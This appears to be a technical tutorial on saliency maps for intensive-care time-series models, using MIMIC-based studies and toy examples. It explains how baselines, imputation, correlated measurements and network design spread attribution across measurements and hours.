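# Saliency maps for clinical time-series models: why importance spreads across measurements and hours, and how to check for it

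## What a saliency map of a patient record shows

A saliency map, or attribution map, is a grid of scores showing how much each part of a prediction model's input mattered to one output. Researchers first used these maps on image classifiers, to highlight the pixels behind a label such as "dog". For a clinical time-series model, the input is a table of measurements over time, and the map has a score for every measurement at every time step.

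Most of this work concerns intensive care, where monitors and frequent blood tests produce dense records. Neural networks trained on those records estimate risks such as a patient dying in hospital or needing a ventilator within the next few hours. They output only a probability, and a saliency map is one attempt to explain it.

Most of the experiments use MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV, public databases of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers over 40,000 patients. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports 73,181 intensive care stays in version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV, and *M3*, a paper on querying the database with language models, reports 94,458 in version 3.0.

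### From a chart to a grid

In a raw patient record, heart rate comes constantly from a monitor, while lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, appears only when someone orders the test. Developers therefore convert the record into a grid by dividing the stay into equal intervals, usually hours, and putting one number in each cell. Each cell represents one measurement at one time step.

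*Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for preparing MIMIC-III data that several later teams reused. If an interval contains several measurements of a variable, the method keeps the last one. If it contains none, the method carries the previous value forward, or uses a preset "normal" value if there is no previous one. It then subtracts each numeric variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a 2 means two standard deviations above average whatever the original unit. The model also receives a mask, a parallel grid of ones and zeros that shows which values were measured and which were filled in.

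Other teams fill the gaps differently. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, average the measurements within each hour, replace missing vital signs with the mean and keep each laboratory value until a new one arrives. An attribution method then scores the filled-in cells as well as the measured ones. If lactate is measured at 6 a.m. and not again until noon, the 6 a.m. value fills six hourly cells, only one of which was measured. Suresh, Hunt and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks*, point out that filling gaps also adds noise and gives the network little information about how reliable a value is.

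Grids of real patient data are large. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 hours and 135 variables from MIMIC-III, or 6,480 cells per patient. Some newer models skip the grid and process a list of events, each with a variable, a value and a time. Yeo and colleagues still arrange these models' internal representations on a time-by-variable grid to explain them.

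A much smaller grid will do for most of what follows. This invented patient has three features over four hours, in standardised units:

| Feature | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lactate | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Sodium | -0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

We treat all twelve values as real measurements. The important signal is lactate at hour 3. The patient is a useful test because heart rate and sodium also peak at that hour, but their peaks are incidental.

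### One prediction or one every hour

Some models make a single prediction after the last time step. In the benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues, the mortality task uses the first 48 hours of the stay to make one prediction, and the diagnosis task uses the whole stay. This is usually called end-of-stay prediction, even when the input ends before the stay does. Other models predict at every step from the observations so far. In the same benchmark, a model for decompensation (rapid deterioration) predicts each hour whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. The benchmark has about 21,000 mortality predictions and 3.4 million hourly decompensation predictions.

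A model that predicts once, at the end of a stay, has one map per patient, and any cell in it may have a nonzero score. A model that predicts at every time step has a separate map for each prediction. The map for the hour-3 prediction cannot include hour 4, and lactate at hour 3 may have very different scores in the maps for the hour-3 and hour-4 predictions. A map is therefore incomplete unless it is labeled with the prediction it explains.

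Most clinical time-series models are recurrent networks, temporal convolutional networks or transformers. A recurrent network, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes the hours in order and keeps a running summary, which it updates from the current hour's values and the previous summary. A temporal convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis. Suresh and colleagues used filters spanning three, four and five hours. A transformer relates every time step to every other and combines them using learned weights, called attention. In their standard form, all three take in each hour's measurements as a single vector.

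### Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion

Write $F(X)$ for the model's output on the grid $X$, and $x_{i,t}$ for feature $i$ at time $t$. Gradient saliency scores a cell by the slope of the output:

$$R_{i,t} = \left|\frac{\partial F(X)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right|$$

Each entry in a saliency map measures how much the model's output would change if one value in the patient record changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this method to image networks. It started from a linear model, where the size of each weight shows how important its input is. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function whose weights are the gradient approximates it near any one input. For colour images, the paper kept only the largest value across each pixel's colour channels, so its map showed which pixels mattered but not which colours. A clinical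 map has to keep its channels separate because they are different measurements, such as heart rate, lactate and sodium.

The gradient can be zero for a measurement that raised the risk score. Suppose a toy model's score rises one for one with standardized lactate at hour 3, from 0 at the average to 1 at one standard deviation above it, and stays at 1 for higher values. If a patient's lactate is two standard deviations above average, a small change in it doesn't affect the score. The gradient is therefore zero and the map is blank, although lactate alone raised the score from 0 to 1. This example is adapted from a one-variable example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

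Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $\bar{X}$: a set of reference values standing for "no information". The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient on the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$R_{i,t} = (x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_{i,t}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{X} + \alpha (X - \bar{X}))}{\partial x_{i,t}}\, d\alpha$$

The score is the cell's share of the change in output between the baseline and this patient. With a baseline of zero, the slope in the toy model is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Lactate at hour 3 therefore scores 1, the average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2. The scores of all cells add up to $F(X) - F(\bar{X})$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with roughly 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

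Occlusion dispenses with gradients. It replaces a value and records what happens to the output:

$$R_{i,t} = F(X) - F(X \text{ with } x_{i,t} \text{ replaced by } \bar{x}_{i,t})$$

A cell can be scored by how much the prediction drops when the cell's information is removed. Zeiler and Fergus did this with photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering parts of the image and observing how the classifier's output changed. Suresh and colleagues applied a coarser version to intensive care data. They replaced a whole feature with random noise and measured how much worse the model predicted across patients. This ranks features for a task but does not score individual cells for a patient. Lactate was among the top five features for predicting both the start and the end of mechanical ventilation.

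On the toy model, replacing the lactate value with 0 drops the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion agrees with integrated gradients. Replacing it with 1.0 leaves the score unchanged, because 1.0 is already at the edge of the flat part. Occlusion can therefore give the same cell all of the importance or none of it, depending only on the replacement value.

### What Shapley values add

Occlusion removes one cell and leaves the others in place, which makes it unreliable when the output depends on a combination of cells. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, much like an alarm that sounds only when two measurements are both high. If the baseline is zero for both inputs and the patient has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 for the patient.

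| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Occlusion hands out 2 units of credit for a change of 1, since removing either input undoes the whole rise. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid the double counting. They start from the baseline, switch the cells to their real values one after another, note the change as each cell joins, and average over every possible order. If $N$ is the set of all cells and $v(S)$ the output when only the cells in $S$ have their real values, the score of cell $i$ is

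$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Shapley values are the only additive scores of this kind that satisfy three conditions at once: they sum to the change in output, an absent input scores zero, and a cell's score never falls when the model changes so that the cell contributes more. They are not necessarily the right answer to the two-input puzzle, however. Integrated gradients assign credit only to $x_1$, the input that limited the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

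This takes a lot of computation, because twelve cells already allow 4,096 combinations, and a real grid has so many that we can only sample them. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it takes 300 hours to explain 137,778 mortality predictions on MIMIC-IV with Kernel SHAP, a common approximation. Integrated gradients did better than Kernel SHAP on a test that removes cells and tracks the prediction, in seven of the paper's nine pairings of model and task. Many of the combinations are also off-distribution, meaning they are unlike any real record. For our patient, they would include a lactate of 2.0 at hour 3 with exactly average values an hour before and after.

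### The map a clinician would want

For the example patient, the ideal map has one entry:

| Feature | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lactate | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Sodium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and occlusion both produce exactly this map for the toy model. For trained networks, the map often highlights the whole hour-3 column, a failure we call same-time-step over-weighting.

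Precision and recall put numbers on the gap between the map and the ideal. Precision is the share of the highlighted cells that are truly informative; recall is the share of the informative cells that the map highlights. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, weight both by the scores themselves, because a few cells usually hold most of the total:

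$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{TP} R}{\sum_{TP} R + \sum_{FP} R} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{TP} R}{\sum_{TP} R + \sum_{FN} R}$$

Here $TP$ are informative cells with high scores, $FP$ uninformative cells with high scores, and $FN$ informative cells with low scores. Suppose a map scores heart rate 0.8, lactate 1.0 and sodium 0.7 at hour 3, and every other cell zero. If lactate is the only informative one of the three, recall is perfect and precision is 1.0 / 2.5, or 0.4. Recall weights each missed cell by its own low score, so an informative cell that scores zero does not count as a miss. It therefore helps to report the unweighted count alongside weighted recall.

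Both measures require knowing which cells are informative. Ismail and colleagues knew this because they planted a signal in chosen cells of a 50-by-50 grid of noise. Even then, a network may classify correctly using only some of the planted cells, so recall can be low either because the map missed cells the network used or because the network didn't use them all. Patient records have no planted signal to compare against.

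### Which hour, which measurement, which direction

A reader can use a saliency map to judge which hour mattered, which measurement mattered, and whether that measurement raised or lowered the prediction. The map may be right about one of these and wrong about the others. The column of high scores above marks the right hour but doesn't show which measurement mattered.

A saliency map can show whether a value raised or lowered the predicted risk only if its scores are signed. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) note in *TIMING* that most recent methods built for time series give unsigned scores, so values that raised the risk look the same as values that lowered it, although users typically want to find those that pushed towards the prediction. The meaning of a sign also depends on the method. Suppose a patient has very low blood pressure, with a standardised value of -2, and the model treats low pressure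 as dangerous. The raw gradient is negative because a higher pressure would reduce the risk. The integrated gradient is positive because this pressure increased the risk compared with an average one. Both signs are correct, and a red cell on a colour scale could stand for either.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Suppose a map marks lactate at hour 3 and a clinician finds it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The map is plausible to this clinician, but it may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Their paper is about language models, but its terms are now used well beyond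 them.

A saliency map's plausibility is easy to confuse with its faithfulness to the model. Jang and colleagues show MIMIC-III maps in which lactate is the most salient feature for patients whose deaths the model predicted. As they observe, this fits the medical literature on raised lactate and mortality, which is evidence of plausibility. To test faithfulness, they separately remove high-scoring cells and measure how far the prediction moves. Yeo and colleagues also deliberately test the two separately. They use removal tests for faithfulness, and for plausibility they check whether the top cells coincide with severe values on SOFA, a standard score of organ failure.

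Some proposals would make maps look more sensible to a doctor. *GARLIC* (2026), which describes an intensive care model with its own attribution map, suggests penalizing high importance on values in the normal range during training. But if the model still relied on a normal value after such training, the map would tend not to show this.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge mistakes such an explanation for the real reasoning behind a prediction of reoffending. The same could happen with a patient record if the network ignored lactate and responded to the small sodium rise at hour 3. A map that marked lactate would reassure clinicians but hide this fault. A faithful map would mark sodium and expose the fault, although it would look wrong to clinicians.

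## Choosing the question and the reference values

Even a faithful map is little help if it doesn't explain what the clinician wants to know. Suppose a patient has been at high risk since admission because of failing kidneys, and an early warning system raises an alert at 3 p.m. The doctor who responds wants to know what has changed since the morning round, but a map of the total risk will mostly highlight signs of the kidney failure, which the doctor already knew about.

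### Why is the risk high, and why did it rise?

Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, treat explaining a rise in predicted risk as a separate problem. They use integrated gradients but take the baseline from the patient's own record. The baseline matches the real record up to the last visit. After that, they replace each new result with the most recent earlier result of the same test, as if nothing had changed.

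One of their examples is a temperature of 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 p.m., 100.2 at 2 p.m. and 100.9 at 3 p.m. To explain a rise in risk between 1:30 and 3 p.m., the baseline carries the 1 p.m. reading forward, giving 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. The noon and 1 p.m. readings are the same in both sequences, so only the 2 and 3 p.m. readings can get a nonzero score. A plain gradient at 102°F may be near zero, but a path from an earlier reading of 98°F crosses the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the risk may climb steeply.

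They tested the method on MIMIC-III. An alert went off when the predicted risk of death had risen by at least half since the twelfth hour after admission and was at least 0.2. One intensive care doctor and two medical students jointly reviewed 40 alerts and judged whether the highlighted results showed that the patient had got worse. A second test was on acute kidney injury, where the definition of the label makes a recent creatinine or urine value the right answer.

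| Method | Mortality alerts: share of top three results judged relevant | Kidney injury: top result correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24% | 10% |
| Gradients, recent results only | 31% | 52% |
| Odds ratios, recent results only | 52% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients from the earlier state | 57% | 55% |

On the mortality alerts, the earlier-state baseline clearly beat plain gradients. It did not clearly beat the odds ratios, which only measure how strongly a result in a given range is associated with death across all patients. Their confidence intervals, 47–68% and 42–62%, mostly overlap. On kidney injury, where scoring did not depend on anyone's judgment of plausibility, the gap to plain gradients shrank to three points. The mortality ratings measure plausibility, and Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts, because a separate model generated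 the alerts.

A case of presumed sepsis shows the difference better than the averages do. The predicted risk had risen from 62.3% to 86.2%. An odds-ratio method picked out a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, but all three had already been abnormal or had not changed. Integrated gradients picked out low urine output, a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean blood pressure of 74. Neither pressure was alarming on its own, but both had fallen after hours at 72 and 95. The reviewers accepted the urine output and both pressures as evidence.

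### Average, healthy or earlier

Jang and colleagues note that most time-series work uses a baseline of zero. This baseline represents an average patient, who in intensive care is ill.

For example, suppose lactate in the training data has an average of 2.5 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 1.5 mmol/L. A healthy lactate of 1.0 mmol/L is then -1 in standardised units, and the example patient's standardised value of 2.0 at hour 3 is 5.5 mmol/L. Suppose also that the toy model now responds over a wider range. Its score is 0 up to a standardised lactate of -1, rises linearly to 1 at +1 with a slope of 0.5, and stays at 1 for higher values.

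For the same patient and model, lactate's score depends on the reference value. With the average as the reference, the path runs from 0 to 2, and the model's output rises along half of it. The average slope is 0.25 over a distance of 2, so lactate scores 0.5. With the healthy value as the reference, the path runs from -1 to 2, and the output rises along two-thirds of it. The average slope is 1/3 over a distance of 3, so lactate scores 1.0. With the patient's own hour-2 value of 0.3, as in the method for explaining a rise, lactate scores 0.35.

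| Lactate at hour 3 | Score against the average | Score against a healthy value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mmol/L | -0.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 mmol/L | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5.5 mmol/L | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The middle row is the dangerous one because a lactate of 2.5 is well above the healthy value and accounts for half of the model's maximum score, but gets zero importance when the baseline is the average. This happens because 2.5 is the average.

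Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe this problem in medical images and in manometry, a recording of pressure in the gullet. In some gullet disorders the normal waves of pressure are absent, so the disease looks like a patch of low values and a baseline of zeros matches it. They propose that a medical baseline should produce a neutral model output, look like a real case, and be close to the patient's own data. For the baseline, they train a generative model to produce a healthy version of each patient's image.

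Generated baselines improved the maps, but only modestly. On the manometry data, the share of total importance outside the diseased region fell from 85% with a baseline of zeros to 72% with the best generated baseline. It fell from 92% to 85% on chest X-rays and from 65% to 60% on brain scans. A simpler baseline, the average of all healthy cases, was unreliable. On brain scans it put 83% of the importance outside the region, which was worse than zeros. A column of textbook normal values may therefore not fix a map of an intensive care record. These results also come from images, and overlap with an annotated region measures only plausibility.

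A tailored healthy baseline can hide a fault in the model, because any cell that the generator leaves unchanged scores exactly zero, whatever the model does with it. Geiger and colleagues present this as an advantage, since healthy tissue should not be highlighted. But if the model wrongly relies on the sodium rise at hour 3, and the generator lowers lactate and leaves sodium unchanged, the map will not show that reliance. The only remaining sign is that the model's output on the supposedly healthy baseline stays high. Printing that output beside the map takes one evaluation of the network per baseline and is worth doing every time.

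Computing the map with two different baselines also helps, because it shows which cells keep their rank. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) does this for recordings of brain activity, using one baseline of zeros and one of random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. If the ranking depends on the baseline, the reader needs to know which baseline was used.

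### Scores for values nobody measured

In the earlier example, lactate was measured at 6 a.m. and carried forward until noon. If a model's score is the average of the last six hourly lactate values, integrated gradients give each of the six cells a sixth of the credit, so five-sixths goes to hours when nobody drew blood. The map is faithful, since the network did receive six numbers, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that hourly measurements confirmed a persistently high lactate.

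Other ways of filling gaps distort the map differently. If developers fill a gap with the average and also use the average as the baseline, every filled cell equals its baseline and scores zero under integrated gradients, even if the network's output is very sensitive to that cell. Linear interpolation fills the gap with values on a straight line between two measurements. If those were taken at 6 a.m. and noon, the 8 a.m. cell holds two-thirds of the 6 a.m. value plus one-third of the noon value, so a high score at 8 a.m. may reflect a result that did not exist until noon.

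The scores of carried-forward values can simply be added back to the measurement they came from. More generally, one can treat the filling-in as the first layer of the network and compute gradients with respect to the real measurements only. Failing that, the map should at least mark which cells hold real measurements.

Direct measurements of how much credit goes to filled-in cells are hard to find. The nearest evidence from health records comes from Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction*. They trained networks on the first 48 hours of MIMIC-III stays, with 100 features in 20-minute windows and interpolated values in the gaps. They computed integrated gradients against a reference patient who had the same tests at the same times, but with every result set to the population median. They plotted four features for one patient. In an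 ordinary recurrent network, the attribution jumped abruptly while the value changed little or not at all. The attribution was smoother in a network that kept the features separate until its last layer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network was too sensitive to short-lived combinations of values. But they chose the four features because the two networks differed most on them, and the plot does not distinguish measured cells from filled-in ones.

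Their baseline also gives every missingness indicator (the mask's ones and zeros) a score of zero, because the baseline patient has the same tests at the same times. Yet the indicators matter to prediction. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, the area under the ROC curve for mortality, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, fell from 0.867 to 0.858. Hardt and colleagues' baseline has the same property. They point out that a test result often exists because a worried clinician ordered it, and that more frequent measurement itself raises the predicted risk. Their map therefore cannot show when an alert goes off partly because staff have started testing more often.

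A small example shows how much depends on this choice. Let $m$ be 1 if lactate was measured and 0 if not, let $v$ be its standardised value, and let the risk score be

$$F = 0.2\,m + 0.3\,m\,v$$

For a patient with $m = 1$ and $v = 2$, the score is 0.8.

| Baseline | Score for the value | Score for the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, and average ($m=1$, $v=0$) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Not measured ($m=0$, $v=0$) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

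With the first baseline, the map shows a high lactate raising the predicted risk. With the second, the decision to test lactate looks more important than the result. Each map is correct for its own comparison, but the path from the second baseline passes through inputs in which lactate is only partly measured, which cannot happen in a real patient.

Sometimes the fact that a measurement was recorded affects a prediction more than its value does. Hardt and colleagues found that a tidal volume of 500 ml, a normal amount of air per breath, was associated with a high risk of death. Staff record tidal volume for patients on ventilators, and they more often fix it at 500 ml in serious cases. A clinician who sees that cell highlighted will look for a problem with the patient's breathing volume but won't find one.

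Models that read a list of events have no imputed cells. In *A Reproducible Post-Valve-Replacement EHR Cohort for Comparative AI Studies*, Blattmann, Katalinic and colleagues (2026) turn the MIMIC-IV records of 3,890 heart-valve patients into sequences of tokens, such as one for a heart rate in the highest range. An unmeasured value has no token, so it cannot receive a score. The analyst still has to choose a baseline. The baseline for *BiPETE* (2025), a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, replaces every token with blank padding but keeps the timing of the visits. Replacing a test's token with padding removes both the result and the record that the test was done, so the token's score combines the two effects that the table separates.

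### Measurements that move together

Haemoglobin and haematocrit are two measures of the red cells in blood, and they rise and fall almost in step. Suppose both are 2 standard deviations below average in an anaemic patient. One model uses only haemoglobin and outputs a score of 2. A second model averages the two measurements and also outputs 2. Integrated gradients assigns 2 to haemoglobin and 0 to haematocrit in the first model, and 1 to each in the second. The two models make the same prediction for every patient whose two measurements agree, and retraining a network from a different random start could produce one model instead of the other. Each map is right about its own model, but the first is not evidence that haematocrit is irrelevant to anaemia.

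Methods that alter one measurement at a time can also produce impossible combinations of linked measurements. If a patient's blood pressure is 210 over 130 and occlusion replaces the upper figure with an average of 120, the network receives 120 over 130, which is impossible. Training did not constrain the network's output for such a record. Integrated gradients scale all the cells down together, which preserves their proportions, but Jang and colleagues warn that the intermediate records may still be unlike any in the training data.

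A preprint from July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), builds a general argument against current methods on this kind of correlation. It considers a forecasting model that receives one variable at two time steps, $x_1$ and then $x_2$, and compares three functions:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2 \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1 \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma (x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

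In Scenario I, the later value is a multiple of the earlier one plus noise: $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \varepsilon$. The earlier value helps predict $x_2$, but $f_1$ does not use it directly, so in the preprint, $x_1$ must score zero under $f_1$. Under $f_2$ it should score above zero. Scenario II has no noise, so $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$. The bracket in $f_3$ is then zero for every real record, and $f_3$ gives the same forecasts as $f_1$. In the preprint, $x_1$ must therefore score zero under $f_3$ too.

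These are the scores for $x_1$, averaged over the data:

| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
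| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt Shapley values to sequences, TS-MULE fits a simple model to altered copies of the series, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies. Every method in the table fails on $f_3$. On $f_1$, which tests whether a method confuses direct and indirect influence, only ShapTime fails by a wide margin. TS-MULE's 0.01 counts as a failure, but the same value counts as a success in the preprint when Dynamask, a learned-mask method, gives it to $x_1$ under $f_2$.

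The title is broader than these results support. The propositions about named methods rest largely on these two-cell experiments, and the theory does not fit them well. According to a proof sketch, Shapley values credit $x_1$ in a model just like $f_1$ because knowing $x_1$ shifts the expected forecast, but KernelSHAP gave $x_1$ a score of 0.00. KernelSHAP usually draws replacement values without regard to the values it keeps, so changing $x_1$ never changes the output of $f_1$. The proof applies to a version of Shapley values that conditions on the known inputs. KernelSHAP passes on $f_1$ and $f_2$ and fails only on $f_3$.

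Giving $x_1$ a nonzero score may not be a failure, because $f_3$ does contain $x_1$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, $f_3 = 1.5x_2 - 0.25x_1$. A patient with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ gets a forecast of 1 from both $f_1$ and $f_3$. If a faulty sensor records $x_1$ as 6, the forecast from $f_1$ is still 1, but the forecast from $f_3$ drops to 0. A developer checking whether the model is safe to install in another hospital, with different equipment and measurement habits, needs a map that shows this dependence, which a score of zero would hide. Such a map is less useful to a clinician who wants to know which reading carried the information about this patient.

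The preprint's requirement that an input score zero if it adds nothing to the others also causes a problem in Scenario II. If $x_2$ is always $\delta x_1$, neither input adds anything to the other. Applied strictly, the rule gives both a score of zero, although the forecast depends on nothing else. When two measurements carry identical information, we cannot tell from the data how to divide the importance between them.

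A realistic baseline does not remove the problem either. In this example a baseline of zero satisfies $x_2 = \delta x_1$, and so does every point on the straight path to the patient. Integrated gradients therefore uses only points that fit the data, but it still gives $x_1$ a score, because each partial derivative measures what would happen if one input moved alone. For the patient above, the scores under $f_3$ are -0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. Under $f_1$ they are 0 and 1. Both sets of scores add up to 1, so a map that reports one total for the two inputs would be the same for both models. Adding up the scores of measurements that move together loses only the detail that varies between equivalent models. Hardt and colleagues took the blunter approach of restricting their explanations to an approved list of tests, with clinicians' preference for haemoglobin over haematocrit in mind.

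Some methods replace a removed value with one that is likely given the rest of the record. FIT and WinIT, which draw the replacement from a learned generator, give $x_1$ a score of zero under both $f_1$ and $f_3$, as the preprint requires. They also give it zero under $f_2$, where the model depends on it directly. An auditor should probably worry more about that missed dependence than about the extra credit under $f_3$.

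### When no cell holds the answer

All of this assumes that the explanation is somewhere in the grid. Consider a model whose risk score is the slope of lactate over four hours, fitted by ordinary least squares. Patient A has values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Patient B has 5, 6, 7 and 8. Lactate rises by 1 an hour in both, so both get a score of 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero produce these maps:

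| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | -0.3 | -0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Patient B | -1.5 | -0.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Either patient, scored by hourly change | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The model ignores the level of lactate and uses its rise, which is a property of the whole row. The first two rows wrongly suggest that the last value was alarming and the early ones were protective, more so in Patient B.

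Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance*, identified this as a systematic failure. They simulated series in which the class depended either on a short distinctive segment or on a hidden property of the whole signal, and tested integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP and two other methods. The maps became uninterpretable when the class depended on the hidden property. Poor classification was generally not the cause. In the extended study, *What about the Latent Space?*, a convolutional network told the classes apart by frequency with 96% accuracy. An LSTM reached only 52% when the classes differed in phase, so its maps in that case had almost nothing to explain. Schröder and colleagues also name trend as a hidden property, but their experiments cover only frequency, phase and amplitude.

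The problem is easy to see with frequency. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a small network by hand to separate waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz, using one filter that passes only the slow waves and another that passes only the fast ones. Integrated gradients over time mark points at regular intervals along the wave, which is accurate but tells the reader very little. Kechris and colleagues then put an inverse transform in front of the network, so that it accepts frequencies as input and gives the same output as before. When they compute the same scores over frequencies, the map has a single entry, at 1 Hz or at 4 Hz.

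Frequency matters for raw EEG and heart traces, but an hourly grid cannot represent a 1 Hz rhythm. For tables of vital signs and blood tests, trend is the likelier problem, and a simpler transform may be enough. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, score the change from each step to the next instead of the value. This produces the last row of the table, which is the same for both patients and spreads the importance over the three hourly rises. A baseline of zero now means "no change", which is easier to defend than "average lactate". Carried-forward cells score zero because their change is zero. Rezaei and Liu tested the idea on heart traces, motion sensors and household appliances, so its value on intensive care records is inferred from the arithmetic.

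The person making the map can choose the transform only if they already suspect a trend or a rhythm. *What about the Latent Space?* suggests treating an unreadable heat map as a hint, then looking at a counterfactual, a similar record that the model puts in the other class. The hint is weak for a multivariate patient record, because filled-in values and correlated measurements also scatter importance.

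## Why an important hour lifts every measurement in it

Importance also spreads when the data have no gaps or correlated measurements. Ismail and colleagues built artificial data like this for their 2020 benchmark. They filled every cell, sampled each feature independently and chose in advance which cells would carry the signal. The saliency maps still marked whole time steps as important.

### Seventy datasets with a known answer

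Each sample in the benchmark is a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps. Ismail and colleagues filled each grid with one of seven kinds of noise, such as independent Gaussian values, sine waves, or series in which each value depends on the one before. They then added 1 to each cell in a chosen block if the sample belonged to the positive class and subtracted 1 if it belonged to the negative class. Combining the seven kinds of noise with ten block layouts gives 70 datasets. In some layouts the block sits in the middle of the grid, and in others it moves from sample to sample. "Rare time" layouts confine the block to a few time steps, and "rare feature" layouts confine it to a few features. In two positional layouts, the class depends on where the block is, not on its sign.

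They trained four kinds of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention (a variant that looks at inputs from several time steps at once), a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They report results from networks with an accuracy above 95%. They ran ten saliency methods on each network. Six use gradients or closely related quantities, three replace or shuffle input values, and one estimates Shapley values by sampling. As a control, they shuffled the scores of a randomly chosen method.

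To score a map, they took its highest-ranked cells until these held 10% of the map's total importance, then 20%, and so on. At each level they replaced the chosen cells with fresh draws from the original noise, which keeps the altered samples close to the training data. They recorded the fall in accuracy and the weighted precision and recall, and summarised each measure by the area under its curve. They also computed precision and recall separately for time steps and features, counting a time step as informative if any of its cells carries signal and a feature as informative if it carries signal at any step.

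### Right step, wrong measurements

The maps were better at finding informative time steps than informative features. Recall was very high and precision very low for features, because most methods highlighted nearly every feature in an informative time step, regardless of its value.

The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of saliency method did, and no method was consistently best. For the plain LSTM, masking the top-scoring cells lowered accuracy about as much as masking random ones, regardless of the saliency method. Switching from one gradient method to another is therefore unlikely to be a good first fix.

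For the temporal convolutional network, gradient saliency had a precision area of 0.328 and a recall area of 0.457 when the block stayed in the middle, and 0.229 and 0.394 when the block moved. The fall in accuracy was a poor guide to which map was best. With the block in the middle, three methods were compared: gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values. SmoothGrad caused the steepest fall but had the lowest precision, while DeepSHAP caused the shallowest fall and had the highest precision.

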